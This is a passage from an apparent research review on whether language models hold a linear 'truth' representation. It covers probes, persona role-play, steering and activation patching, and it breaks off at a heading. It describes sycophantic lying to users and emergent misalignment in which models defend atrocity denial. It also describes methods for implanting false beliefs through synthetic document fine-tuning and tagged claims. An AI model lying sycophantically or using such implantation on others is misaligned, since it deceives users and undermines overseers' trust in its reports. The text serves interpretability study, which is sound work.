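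Ying and colleagues compared language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on four of the factual domains scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both Llama 70B and Llama 8B before post-training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards. Qwen models showed a similar change only when the probes were trained with a heavier penalty on large weights. Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods, which might help to explain why assistants are more sycophantic. The experiment did not test whether this change causes the behaviour.

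### What joint training can show

A probe trained on several domains can work on all of them even if the model has no single concept of truth, because a classifier can add together unrelated features. Suppose a model uses separate features to judge geography, chemistry and history. If we list the features in that order, true statements in the three subjects are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and false ones have −1 in place of 1. A geography probe, (1, 0, 0), gives every chemistry statement a score of 0, whether it is true or false. A probe trained on both geography and chemistry can use (1, 1, 0) and classify both perfectly.

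Suppose a second model has a common truth feature, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in every subject. It also has a familiarity feature, which is 2 for true geography statements and −2 for false ones, but takes either value at random in other subjects. A difference-in-means probe trained on geography uses both features, with weights (1, 2). In chemistry it gives true statements scores of 5 or −3 and false ones 3 or −5, so its AUROC is 0.75. A probe trained jointly on both subjects can separate true from false statements in each by using only the common feature.

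| Model | Geography probe on chemistry | Joint probe on geography and chemistry | Same joint probe on history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Common feature | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last column clearly distinguishes the two models, because it tests the joint probe on a subject absent from training. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples from the domains it was trained on, and both models would pass that test.

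Under the joint labels, the probe had to rank true statements as honest in the factual domains and false statements as honest under inverted expectations. A feature for literal truth cannot produce both rankings, but a feature for the prescribed answer could, since that answer is true in the first case and false in the second. The joint probe's success on both kinds of data is therefore better evidence of a common feature for following the prompt's instructions than of a common feature for truth.

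In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes work on tasks left out of their training. A probe trained on Llama 2 7B using only TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that benchmark but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained on more than 40 datasets and tested on kinds of task that were absent from training, such as summarisation and short factual questions. Accuracy rose to about 70%. The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount, and about ten examples from each dataset were enough for good performance.

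This is the strongest evidence here that some of what a probe learns from many subjects carries over to new ones. However, the shared feature may be something other than truth. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, so a probe could partly rely on differences between GPT-4 Turbo's writing and the original answers. The probe also combined activations from several parts of the model, so its success does not show that any single layer contains a universal truth direction.

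### Three readings of failed transfer

When a probe trained in one context fails in another, there are at least three possible explanations:

1. The model has no truth feature common to both contexts.
2. A common feature exists, but training in one context led the probe to something else.
3. The model's own assessment changed, or it never formed one in the new context.

Three tests would help to tell them apart, provided that the researchers know the correct answers:

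| Reading | Probe retrained in the new context | Joint probe on a context left out of training | Model's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common feature | Works | Fails | Unchanged |
| Common feature missed | Works | Works | Unchanged |
| Assessment changed or missing | Fails, unless the activations keep the truth separately | May fail even if a common feature exists | Changed or missing |

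The results for typos and translation fit the third reading best, because retrained probes and the model's own verdicts both got worse. The failure on negated statements fits the second, because retraining restores accuracy and a mixture of affirmative and negated statements yields a direction that also works on new topics. The failed transfer from short lists of cities to longer ones could fit either of the first two readings. Retraining recovered much of the accuracy, but nobody has shown that a joint probe would work on another kind of counting problem.

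Sycophantic lying is the most difficult case. Ying and colleagues treat the model's answer without the user's suggestion as its true belief, so any switch to the user's answer counts as a lie. But the user claims to be an expert, so the model may have come to believe the user's answer. It switched less often when it was confident in its original answer, and less often when that answer was correct. A model that sensibly deferred to experts when unsure would behave the same way. A truth probe that tracked the model's new belief would then appear to miss a lie.

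Probes trained on sycophancy can accurately distinguish cases in which the model kept its answer from cases in which it switched, but they could do this using only a feature for disagreement between the user and the model's first answer. Asking the model again in the same conversation would help little, because a sycophantic model might repeat the user's answer. A better test would check whether the model uses its original answer in a later task that depends on it. Cooney and colleagues used this kind of test when a model's French translation revealed its assumption about the user's gender. If the model continued to rely on its original answer while agreeing with the user, that would be good evidence that it was lying. If it relied on the user's answer instead, the probe's failure would be little evidence about whether lies and ordinary falsehoods share a truth feature.

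## Changing the persona and changing the belief

Sycophantic answers leave it unclear whether a model has changed its belief or only its words, but researchers can cause each change deliberately. Giving the model a new persona, such as Charles Darwin, should change what it says but not what it believes. Retraining it on documents that treat a false claim as fact should change both. A feature that represents the model's own belief should therefore stay the same under a new persona but change after retraining.

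| Feature | New persona | Implanted belief |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own belief | Stays | Changes |
| Active persona's outlook | Changes | Changes, if the assistant says what the model believes |
| Common human belief | Stays | Changes, if the documents present the claim as widely accepted |
| Actual truth | Stays | Stays |

### The persona hypothesis

A model may learn to tell true from false partly by inferring who is speaking. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that a model groups reliable sources into a "truthful persona", infers from the context whether that persona is speaking, and writes accordingly. Internet text comes from many sources, such as the BBC and the conspiracy site InfoWars. The paper assumes that no source is right about everything, so a model that only imitated individual sources would have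 no general notion of truth. But the model could group reliable sources together because they resemble one another, for example in their formal style and in the facts they agree on.

In Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, a linear probe could predict from a TruthfulQA question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked at about 0.65 out of 1, which is better than guessing. A question such as "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" contains a false assumption, which suggests an unreliable speaker.

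The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on some of the questions and tested it on others. The facts were unrelated, so learning that blood type does not affect personality could not help it answer a question about climate.

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA (automatic judge) | Truthful answers on other misconceptions (human judges) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 59.4% |
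| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 45.3% |

Something general had changed, since 74.4% is far more than unrelated facts could explain. Part of the change may be a shortcut of answering "no", which is often the right answer on TruthfulQA. On the other misconceptions, truthful training added only 5 points, less than the margin of error of about 11. Untruthful training had a clear effect on both sets.

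In a third experiment, Joshi and colleagues controlled all the training data by training a small model from scratch on equations written by invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so that "3 op 2" might equal 5 for a truthful agent and 1 for an untruthful one. In one version, some agents were truthful on nearly every operator. In the other, each agent was truthful on a different subset, so there was no truthful group. Probes predicted the truthfulness of the model's answers better in the first version. In that version alone, the model also reliably extended an agent's truthfulness to an operator it had never seen that agent use.

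This makes the persona the most serious rival to truth. Plausibility and negation merely coincide with truth in some datasets, but if the hypothesis is right, the model represents truth as "a reliable speaker would say this". A linear probe could also pick up the persona, since *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a low-dimensional "persona space" in models' activations, mapped with vectors for hundreds of character types.

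Under the hypothesis, a probe might read either what the character now speaking would accept or what reliable speakers in general would accept. Switching the character changes only the first, so persona experiments can rule out only that possibility. Joshi and colleagues say that the shared features may be spurious.

### Role-playing historical figures

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, carried out the most detailed test of the persona intervention. They chose historical figures because it is fairly clear what such people believed and equally clear what is true today. Their 15 main personas were ten real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. Four of them are, with examples for Darwin:

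| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Light travels through a luminiferous aether ("era-believed") | The Sun orbits the Earth ("era-false") |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection ("era-true") | The continents drift ("era-disbelieved") |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement, which cover similar topics but differ in whether the persona would accept them. A probe that measures truth should score them alike, whereas a probe that measures what the active persona would accept should score the aether claim about as high as the claim about natural selection.

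The researchers induced change in five ways, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name, let the model infer who it was.
- Persona fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training, a heavier procedure, taught the model to prefer answers that followed a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on self-descriptions in character.
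- Fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly elsewhere.

The first four methods targeted historical characters. The fifth did not involve a character, so the researchers tested it on false claims in 13 categories, including denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

The researchers used a truth probe, trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements, to score the activation at the end of each claim. They also ran behavioural tests, in which they presented a claim as the model's own statement and then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree") or asked a question whose answer depended on it. Another language model judged whether the model stood by the claim and whether it used the claim in its reasoning.

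Judges rated the model as in character in 100% of identity answers after the system prompt and 98.4% after persona fine-tuning, but only 50.4% after 32 biographical facts.

### A gap of 0.93 and a lift of 0.05

Sturgeon and colleagues report a "protection gap" of +0.93 for era-believed statements after persona fine-tuning, but a "lift" of only +0.05. The two numbers measure different things, so they are compatible even though the first suggests a large change in what the model takes to be true and the second suggests almost none.

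The protection gap is the change in the average era-believed score minus the change in the average era-false score. It can be large even if the era-believed score never rises. The changes at layer 30 show how:

| Kind of statement | System prompt | Persona fine-tuning | 32 biographical facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | −0.91 | −0.07 | −0.50 |
| Era-false | −1.88 | −1.67 | −1.38 |
| Protection gap | +0.97 | +1.60 | +0.88 |

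Every score fell, but the era-believed scores fell least. Scores for era-true statements fell by 1.00 after persona fine-tuning, so a falling score does not mean that the model had come to doubt a statement. The +0.93 comes from layer 56, where the measurement is more trustworthy than at layer 30. The probe was trained on plain text, and when the statements were in chat format, it could not separate true from false at layer 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56.

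The lift is the change in score for the era-believed statements alone, on a scale where 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. For example, if those averages were 8 raw units apart, a raw change of 0.8 would be a lift of 0.1. The lift also uses a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model, whereas the gap of +0.93 uses the original probe.

On the calibrated scale, era-believed statements scored 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, and era-true statements scored 0.86. Fine-tuning raised the era-believed scores by 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38. These statements were plausible falsehoods, which may be why they started well above zero. If the probe tracked the persona's outlook, their scores should have risen by 0.48, to about 0.86, which is roughly ten times the actual rise. Era-disbelieved statements such as continental drift should also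 have dropped relative to era-true ones, but prompting, biographical facts and persona fine-tuning produced no significant drop.

In Llama, some of the protection gap does not depend on the persona. When the researchers replaced the biographical facts with encyclopedia-style facts of similar length, the layer 30 gap was still +0.33 to +0.36, compared with +0.88 for the matching biography. Facts from other characters' lives gave a gap of +0.67. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

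### Character training and emergent misalignment

The heavier methods changed more than the model's manner of speaking. These are the results for Llama:

| Intervention | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim | Movement of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.05 |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.124 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

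The last column mixes two measures. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment is a lift at layer 56, averaged over denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible. The +0.124 for character training is a calibrated protection gap at layer 30, so it already subtracts the change in era-false statements. At layer 56, this gap was +0.201 after character training and less than 0.04 after persona fine-tuning. Ordinary factual falsehoods rose by only 0.01 in the misaligned model, so subtracting that rise leaves about +0.27. The fairer comparison is between +0.201 and about +0.27, which are much closer than +0.124 and +0.28.

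The choice of probe matters even more. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so the researchers retrained the probe on each modified model. But a retrained probe may learn a different feature, as Jayabahu found, so they also scored the modified models with the original probe.

| Probe at layer 56 | Character training (gap) | Emergent misalignment (lift) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the modified model | +0.20 | +0.28 |
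| Original probe and scale | +0.04 | +0.52 |

Retraining therefore did not cause the misaligned model's shift. For character training, keeping the original direction but recalculating its scale on the modified model gave +0.39, about ten times the result with the original scale. The effect was positive every time, but its size is very uncertain.

Rotation of the truth direction is not specific to emergent misalignment. At layer 56, the cosine between the directions before and after training was 0.58 for misalignment training, and averaged 0.40 for character training and 0.82 for persona fine-tuning. Character training therefore rotated the direction more than misalignment training did. Sturgeon and colleagues see the rotation as a sign that emergent misalignment changes a model's worldview while role-play does not, but they compare the 0.58 with a persona fine-tuning cosine of 0.97 from layer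 30. The two misaligned Qwen models had cosines of 0.35 and 0.49.

The best interpretation is that the misaligned models partly changed what they represent as true, along with other changes that nobody has yet separated from this one. Their training data was about medicine, but the probe's scores rose most for claims about history, so the effect extended beyond the subject of the training. The probe might have registered a change in moral attitude instead, because the "true" statement in each pair could be either the factually correct one or the morally better one. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation in Llama, where scores rose by only 0.03 for endorsements of violence and 0.07 for endorsements of crime, but by 0.29 for denial of atrocities and 0.16 for conspiracy theories. The models might also have adopted a villainous character, but a change of character alone had hardly affected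 the probe's scores in the role-play experiments.

### Persona endorsement and truth

To test whether the truth probe was only detecting what the persona endorsed, the researchers trained a second probe to separate statements believed in the persona's era from statements considered false then. The second probe was 95.2% accurate, and the cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, no larger in magnitude than for two random directions.

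This is weaker evidence than it looks, because probes at right angles can still give correlated scores, as Ying and colleagues' similarity measure shows. The endorsement probe may also have learned to recognise old-fashioned subject matter, such as the aether, instead of endorsement. The truth probe's own scores are more informative. They averaged +0.41 for era-true statements, −1.10 for era-believed ones and −0.97 for era-false ones, so the probe did not score falsehoods that the persona would accept higher than other falsehoods.

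Neither result rules out that the model is representing the ordinary assistant's beliefs rather than truth. The assistant accepts natural selection and rejects the aether, so a feature that tracks its beliefs would match a truth feature on both claims. The model could also keep tracking the assistant's beliefs while playing another character.

### Implanting a belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) changed the belief instead. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a description of a world where a false claim is true, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. A language model then writes tens of thousands of documents set in that world, including textbooks, news articles and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

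The model used the implanted claims in tasks that never mentioned them. When the researchers warned it that it had just learned something false and asked it to reason from first principles, it mostly kept to the claim. It also kept to the claim when a second model argued with it over four turns. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

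The researchers then applied a truth probe trained on unrelated general knowledge. For most implanted claims, the probe now classified the false answer as true and the original answer as false. The table at the start predicts this result for a feature that tracks the model's belief. The result also counts against the probe tracking actual truth, which had not changed. The probe could still be tracking common human belief, because textbooks and news reports that state a claim as fact also imply that most people accept it.

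The researchers also ran a harder test of whether any direction could still expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, with the correct labels, and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but among the most plausible ones it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

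The model may therefore have kept some record that the less plausible claims were false, or the probe may have detected traces of the training. When the researchers broke one such probe down into simpler features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text was. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so their claims could look unusual even to a model that fully believed them.

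### When prompts move the probe

Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant claims with a persuasive system prompt alone. This also reversed the standard truth probe's classifications, almost as if the model had been retrained. But the prompted model often abandoned the claims when challenged, so a reversed probe score is not enough to show a lasting change of belief.

Conversations can have the same effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. The researchers had trained their probe on ordinary questions and on the same questions after an instruction that it was "opposite day", so that it would not simply read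 the prescribed answer. They measured

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the other answer)

which is negative when the probe ranks the answers backwards overall. For questions about the subject of each conversation, the margin turned negative. For general science questions it changed little. When the script had two copies of the model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side it was taking.

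This seems to directly contradict the Darwin results. One difference is that Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply, where the role's preferred answer matters most, while Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement in the user's message. This difference cannot fully explain the conflict, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's turn.

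A more likely explanation is that the chakra conversation argued for the claims that the probe later scored, as Slocum and colleagues' prompts did. The Darwin prompt described a man and left the model to infer his views on the aether. If so, a character description is the cleaner persona intervention, because a conversation that asserts the claims also gives the model apparent evidence for them. But role-play seems to matter too, since the scores hardly moved after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun.

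### Directions that depend on the persona

A persona can change a direction itself as well as the scores along it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness differs with the model's persona. Probes and steering vectors taken from the ordinary assistant persona may therefore work less well for other personas. If the same holds for truth, a low score under an unusual persona could mean that the probe no longer fits, rather than that the model disbelieves the statement.

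Other properties keep a common direction across personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a vector that tracks which tasks a model prefers, even as prompts change those preferences. So a direction can stay useful across personas while the values along it change. To check whether truth behaves the same way, researchers can compare a frozen probe with one refitted under the new persona.

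### What a character believes

A model that plays Darwin needs to represent Darwin's beliefs as well as its own. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang, which found that language models represent their own beliefs and other people's linearly. If the two kinds of belief have separate directions, the model can change one without changing the other.

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how a model works out what a character believes. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them thinks a container holds. Suppose the right answer was coffee in the first story and tea in the second. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the second story into the first. In Llama-3-70B, copying it at a layer after 56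 made the model answer "tea". Copying it at a layer between 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the first story.

The middle layers must therefore have contained a pointer, something like "the drink mentioned first", rather than the drink itself. The model followed the pointer back to the story only when it needed the answer. It could similarly work out Darwin's view of the aether only when it has to write his reply. The activation at the end of a statement would then show the model's own assessment, with little trace of Darwin's. This is speculative, because the stories state the events that give rise to each belief, while the model has to get Darwin's beliefs from its training.

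### The circularity objection

Most of these studies use a truth probe to decide whether a model's representation of truth has changed, which assumes what the experiments are meant to test. If the probe tracks common human belief, a Darwin prompt won't change its scores but synthetic textbooks will, which is the same pattern we would see if it tracked the model's own beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

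The behavioural tests provide evidence that does not depend on a probe. After persona fine-tuning, the model stood by era-true claims 64.9% of the time, era-believed claims 14.2% and era-false claims 0.5%. The character would accept both era-true and era-believed claims, and received the same challenge on each. A model guided only by the character's outlook should have defended them about equally, so it was apparently also drawing on its own view of what is true. This comparison is more informative than any single retraction, because a retraction could also come from the character's described personality. In Sturgeon and colleagues' example, Darwin withdrew the aether claim because he was no physicist, but his prompt had described him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty.

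The test results were also weakly correlated with probe scores on individual claims. Persona models defended about 7% of the claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was 0.21, and it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas. It was still 0.15 when the researchers used the change in each claim's score rather than the score itself, so initial differences in plausibility do not fully explain it.

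For emergent misalignment, probe scores and behavior no longer agree. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary factual errors whose probe scores had barely moved. Within a category, a claim's score did not predict whether the model would defend it. Misalignment training seems to have made the models more likely to defend claims in general, but that does not fully explain the results, since Llama defended its misaligned falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%). The reasoning test has a similar weakness. The researchers had placed the claim in the model's own earlier turn, so a model that merely stayed consistent with that turn would pass.

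Reading activations with a method that needs no statements labelled true or false can also avoid the circle. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a "Jacobian lens" to translate middle-layer activations into words, then counted words such as "false" and "wrong". They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a special tag, so that the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. After training on 10,000 claims, the model acted on new claims without citing the tag in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training.

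When the original model processed text that relied on a false claim in the tag, the lens often showed words for falsity. These words were about as rare in the trained model as in a model retrained on that particular claim, which supports the view that training on synthetic documents changes more than the model's output. Although the lens showed little difference between these two models, the trained model gave in to pressure more readily. Fewer signs of disbelief therefore do not establish firm belief. The lens also cannot distinguish a claim the model takes to be true from one it takes to be only widely accepted.

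None of these studies combined the two interventions, which would be a stronger test. Researchers could implant the belief that cakes bake at 450°F and then have the model play a baker who has always used 350°F. A feature for the persona's outlook should favour 350°F, while a feature for the model's belief should favour 450°F. If the synthetic documents also described 450°F as a recent discovery that most bakers still reject, a feature for common human belief should favour 350°F too.

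## What interventions on activations add

Personas and implanted beliefs change many activations at once. Researchers can also edit activations directly, at chosen layers and tokens, while keeping the prompt and weights the same. Such an edit can show that a model uses the information a probe detects, which the probe's accuracy alone cannot show. However, most of these experiments measure only whether the model's verdict changes between "true" and "false", and the verdict could also change if the edit altered a property other than truth that the probe might be detecting.

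### Adding, erasing and swapping

Suppose a probe's direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The activation at the end of a false statement is *x* = (2, 1), with a score of 2, and the one at the end of a true statement is *x*′ = (7, 1), with a score of 5. An experimenter can edit the false statement's activation in several ways:

| Operation | Formula | Result | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
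| Adding the direction (steering) | *x* + 5*v* | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Erasing the direction | *x* − (*v · x*)*v* | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Swapping the whole activation | *x*′ | (7, 1) | 5 |
| Swapping only along the direction | *x* + (*v · x*′ − *v · x*)*v* | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |

Swapping, also called activation patching, replaces some or all of an activation with values recorded while the model processed another input. Swapping only the component along a probe's direction can give a false statement's activation the probe score of a true statement while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The resulting activation may be unlike any the model computes by itself.

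Erasing sets the score to 0, which is lower than either statement's score, so a model that used this direction might treat the statement as even more false. Setting the score to 3.5, halfway between the two statements' scores, would remove the information without pushing the model toward true or false.

Erasure can also test whether information is present. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues that no linear probe does better than a constant guess if the true and false activations have the same average. Erasing the difference in means makes the averages equal. In the four-statement example at the start, erasing (1, 1) leaves only the difference between each activation's two numbers, which is 3 and −2 for the true statements and 0 and 1 for the false ones, so both pairs average 0.5. Erasing any other single direction leaves the averages unequal. This explains how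 Jayabahu could erase the direction of a logistic-regression probe and still recover the bit with a new one.

### Three levels of causal evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence about a model's internals into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to truth, they are:

| Level | Question | Evidence |
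|---|---|---|
| Associational | Does the activation predict whether the statement is true? | A probe |
| Interventional | Does changing the activation change the model's answers, on average over some prompts? | Adding, erasing or swapping |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have answered differently in this conversation if it had taken the statement to be true? | An edit to this conversation, plus an account of what the edit changes and what stays fixed |

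Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and found that readers could take roughly half to be stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes". A successful swap shows that changing one component is sufficient to change the output, but the model might not need that component, and changing others might have the same effect. Successful steering shows that a direction can control the output. To claim that the model represents honesty along that direction requires more evidence, for example that the effect transfers to other kinds of data and that steering does not affect other concepts.

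Researchers can partly answer counterfactual questions about a language model, because they can rerun exactly the same conversation with an edit to its activations. However, it is hard to know which edit amounts to the model taking the statement to be true.

### The experiments of 2023

Marks and Tegmark began by swapping whole activations in LLaMA-2-13B. Their prompt contained two statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which made the statement true. Swaps had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the activation already translated directly into words such as "true". They took the activations at the end of the statement to represent its truth.

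They then added probe directions to those activations. The probes had been trained on other subjects, such as cities, and the test statements were translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". An effect of 0 means the model's verdict did not change, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones, or the reverse.

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
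|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities with negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities with negations, contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three methods trained on cities classified the translations about equally well, so accuracy did not predict how well a direction would steer. The mismatch was even clearer for number comparisons, where adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training statements made probes more accurate on the translations. On the 13B model, the same addition cut the false-to-true effect of the difference-in-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26.

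The most awkward result is in the bottom row. That direction came from text with no factual content and separated only likely last words from unlikely ones. Yet on the 13B model, it had about four fifths of the best truth direction's effect in turning false verdicts into true ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the translations, but they leave the question open. Steering negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would be a better test. If the direction works by making a statement seem more probable, it should push the verdict toward false there.

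### Truth cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked whether several directions can each control the verdict. They trained sets of up to five directions, all at right angles, on models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families. A cone consists of every mixture of these directions with no negative weights. Training rewarded each direction for three effects:

- Adding it to a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
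- Erasing it from a true statement makes the model answer "No".
- Neither edit changes the model's responses to unrelated instructions much.

Yu and colleagues then tested 64 random mixtures of the directions in each cone. With five directions, the edits switched 100% of answers in the 7B and 14B Qwen models and 97.3% in Gemma-2-9B, but only 65.3% in the 3B Qwen model and 27.1% in Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-2-9B, one direction in each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference in means, and the others had cosines near zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference in means captures only part of how models represent truth.

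A direction that only pushes towards "Yes" would meet the two training goals that concern statements, because adding it produces "Yes" and erasing it produces "No". The unrelated instructions, such as summarising and rewriting, would not expose a general tendency to agree. When allowed to use any word, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". The edits therefore changed something more general than one output word, but it could still be agreement rather than truth.

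The number of directions is also weak evidence that truth has several parts. Suppose a single direction *w* controls the answer. Five mutually orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5, about 0.45, with *w*. Adding any of them moves the answer 45% as far as adding the same length of *w*, so every mixture in the cone moves it in the same direction. Erasing one would have only about a fifth of the effect of erasing *w*, so successful erasure is somewhat better evidence of separate structure.

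### From base models to assistants

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether truth directions persist after post-training. They computed a truth direction as a difference in means in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, then used it to read and steer the assistant version, called Instruct. A probe from the base model classified Instruct's activations for statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, versus 94.7% for Instruct's own probe. They also transferred a direction that makes models refuse requests.

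| Edit to Instruct | Using Instruct's own direction | Using the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, statements about cities | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Truth, general facts | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Refusal, added to harmless requests | 100% refused | 8% refused |

In the truth rows, 1 means that the model became certain of the opposite verdict. The truth result was not guaranteed, since some directions, such as the one for refusal, do not survive the training. Results on Mistral models were similar.

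The activations came from the last token of a prompt with four worked examples, just before the model answered TRUE or FALSE. In LLaMA-2-13B, activations at this position directly encoded the verdict, so the direction that carries over may represent the verdict the prompt calls for. Du and colleagues tested only plain statements, so the result is also compatible with Ying and colleagues' finding that post-training changes how models represent sycophantic lies.

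### Crossing truth with the required answer

In all these steering experiments, the right response to a true statement was "TRUE" or "Yes", so changing the model's representation of truth, its representation of the prescribed answer, or its preference for one word would flip the verdict. A flip rate also needs a control, because an edit that merely damages a model until it guesses will change about half of its yes-or-no answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested directions for an answer that a model had settled on before writing out its reasoning. It reports that steering towards the opposite answer changed more answers than steering at right angles to that direction, but that the effect of steering at right angles was not negligible.

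*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* proposes controlling for general disruption by comparing how much steering raises the probability of correct words with how much it raises that of random words. This rules out edits that shift all words alike, but it doesn't separate truth from the prescribed answer, because the correct word is still the prescribed one.

A fuller test would vary the instruction and the answer code, as in Jayabahu's game. The model reads a false statement and must report either its truth value or the opposite, using the letters L and K. The experimenter adds the supposed truth direction at the end of the statement. The last three columns give the letter the model should produce if the edit changes only one thing:

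| Instruction | Letter for "true" | The statement now seems true | The prescribed answer is now "true" | The model now prefers L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully | L | L | L | L |
| Report truthfully | K | K | K | L |
| Report the opposite | L | K | L | L |
| Report the opposite | K | L | K | L |

The existing steering experiments correspond to the top row, where all three explanations predict the same letter. The full set separates them even when an edit does several things at once. Let *k* be +1 if L stands for "true" and −1 if K does, and let *r* be +1 for truthful instructions and −1 for opposite ones. The push towards L, measured in log-odds, is then

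push = *a* + *bk* + *ckr*

where *a* is the preference for the letter, *b* the effect on the prescribed answer and *c* the effect on truth. If the pushes in the four rows are 3, −1, 1 and 1, then *a*, *b* and *c* all equal 1. An experimenter who ran only the top row would see a push of 3 and might attribute all of it to truth.

Researchers should also apply the same edit to true statements. A direction that switched the model between honesty and deception would match the truth column for false statements, but it would also reverse the answers about true statements, which a truth direction should leave unchanged. The model must also follow both instructions reliably and have room to change its answers, which the reward-trained models in Jayabahu's game hardly did.

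In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) test inferences instead of verdicts. They move the activation of a premise along a probe's direction and measure whether a related hypothesis also moves along it. For example, making "All the shops are closed" seem true should also make "The bakery is closed" seem true. They conclude that such directions causally affect how a model uses its context. This comes closer to showing that a feature plays the role of truth, because a preference for the word "Yes" would not obviously make a hypothesis move with its premise. But a character's beliefs also support inferences, so the direction could still represent what the model's persona believes. They also found that contexts that should not affect a statement's truth often changed the probes' output.

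### Steering vectors that are not unique

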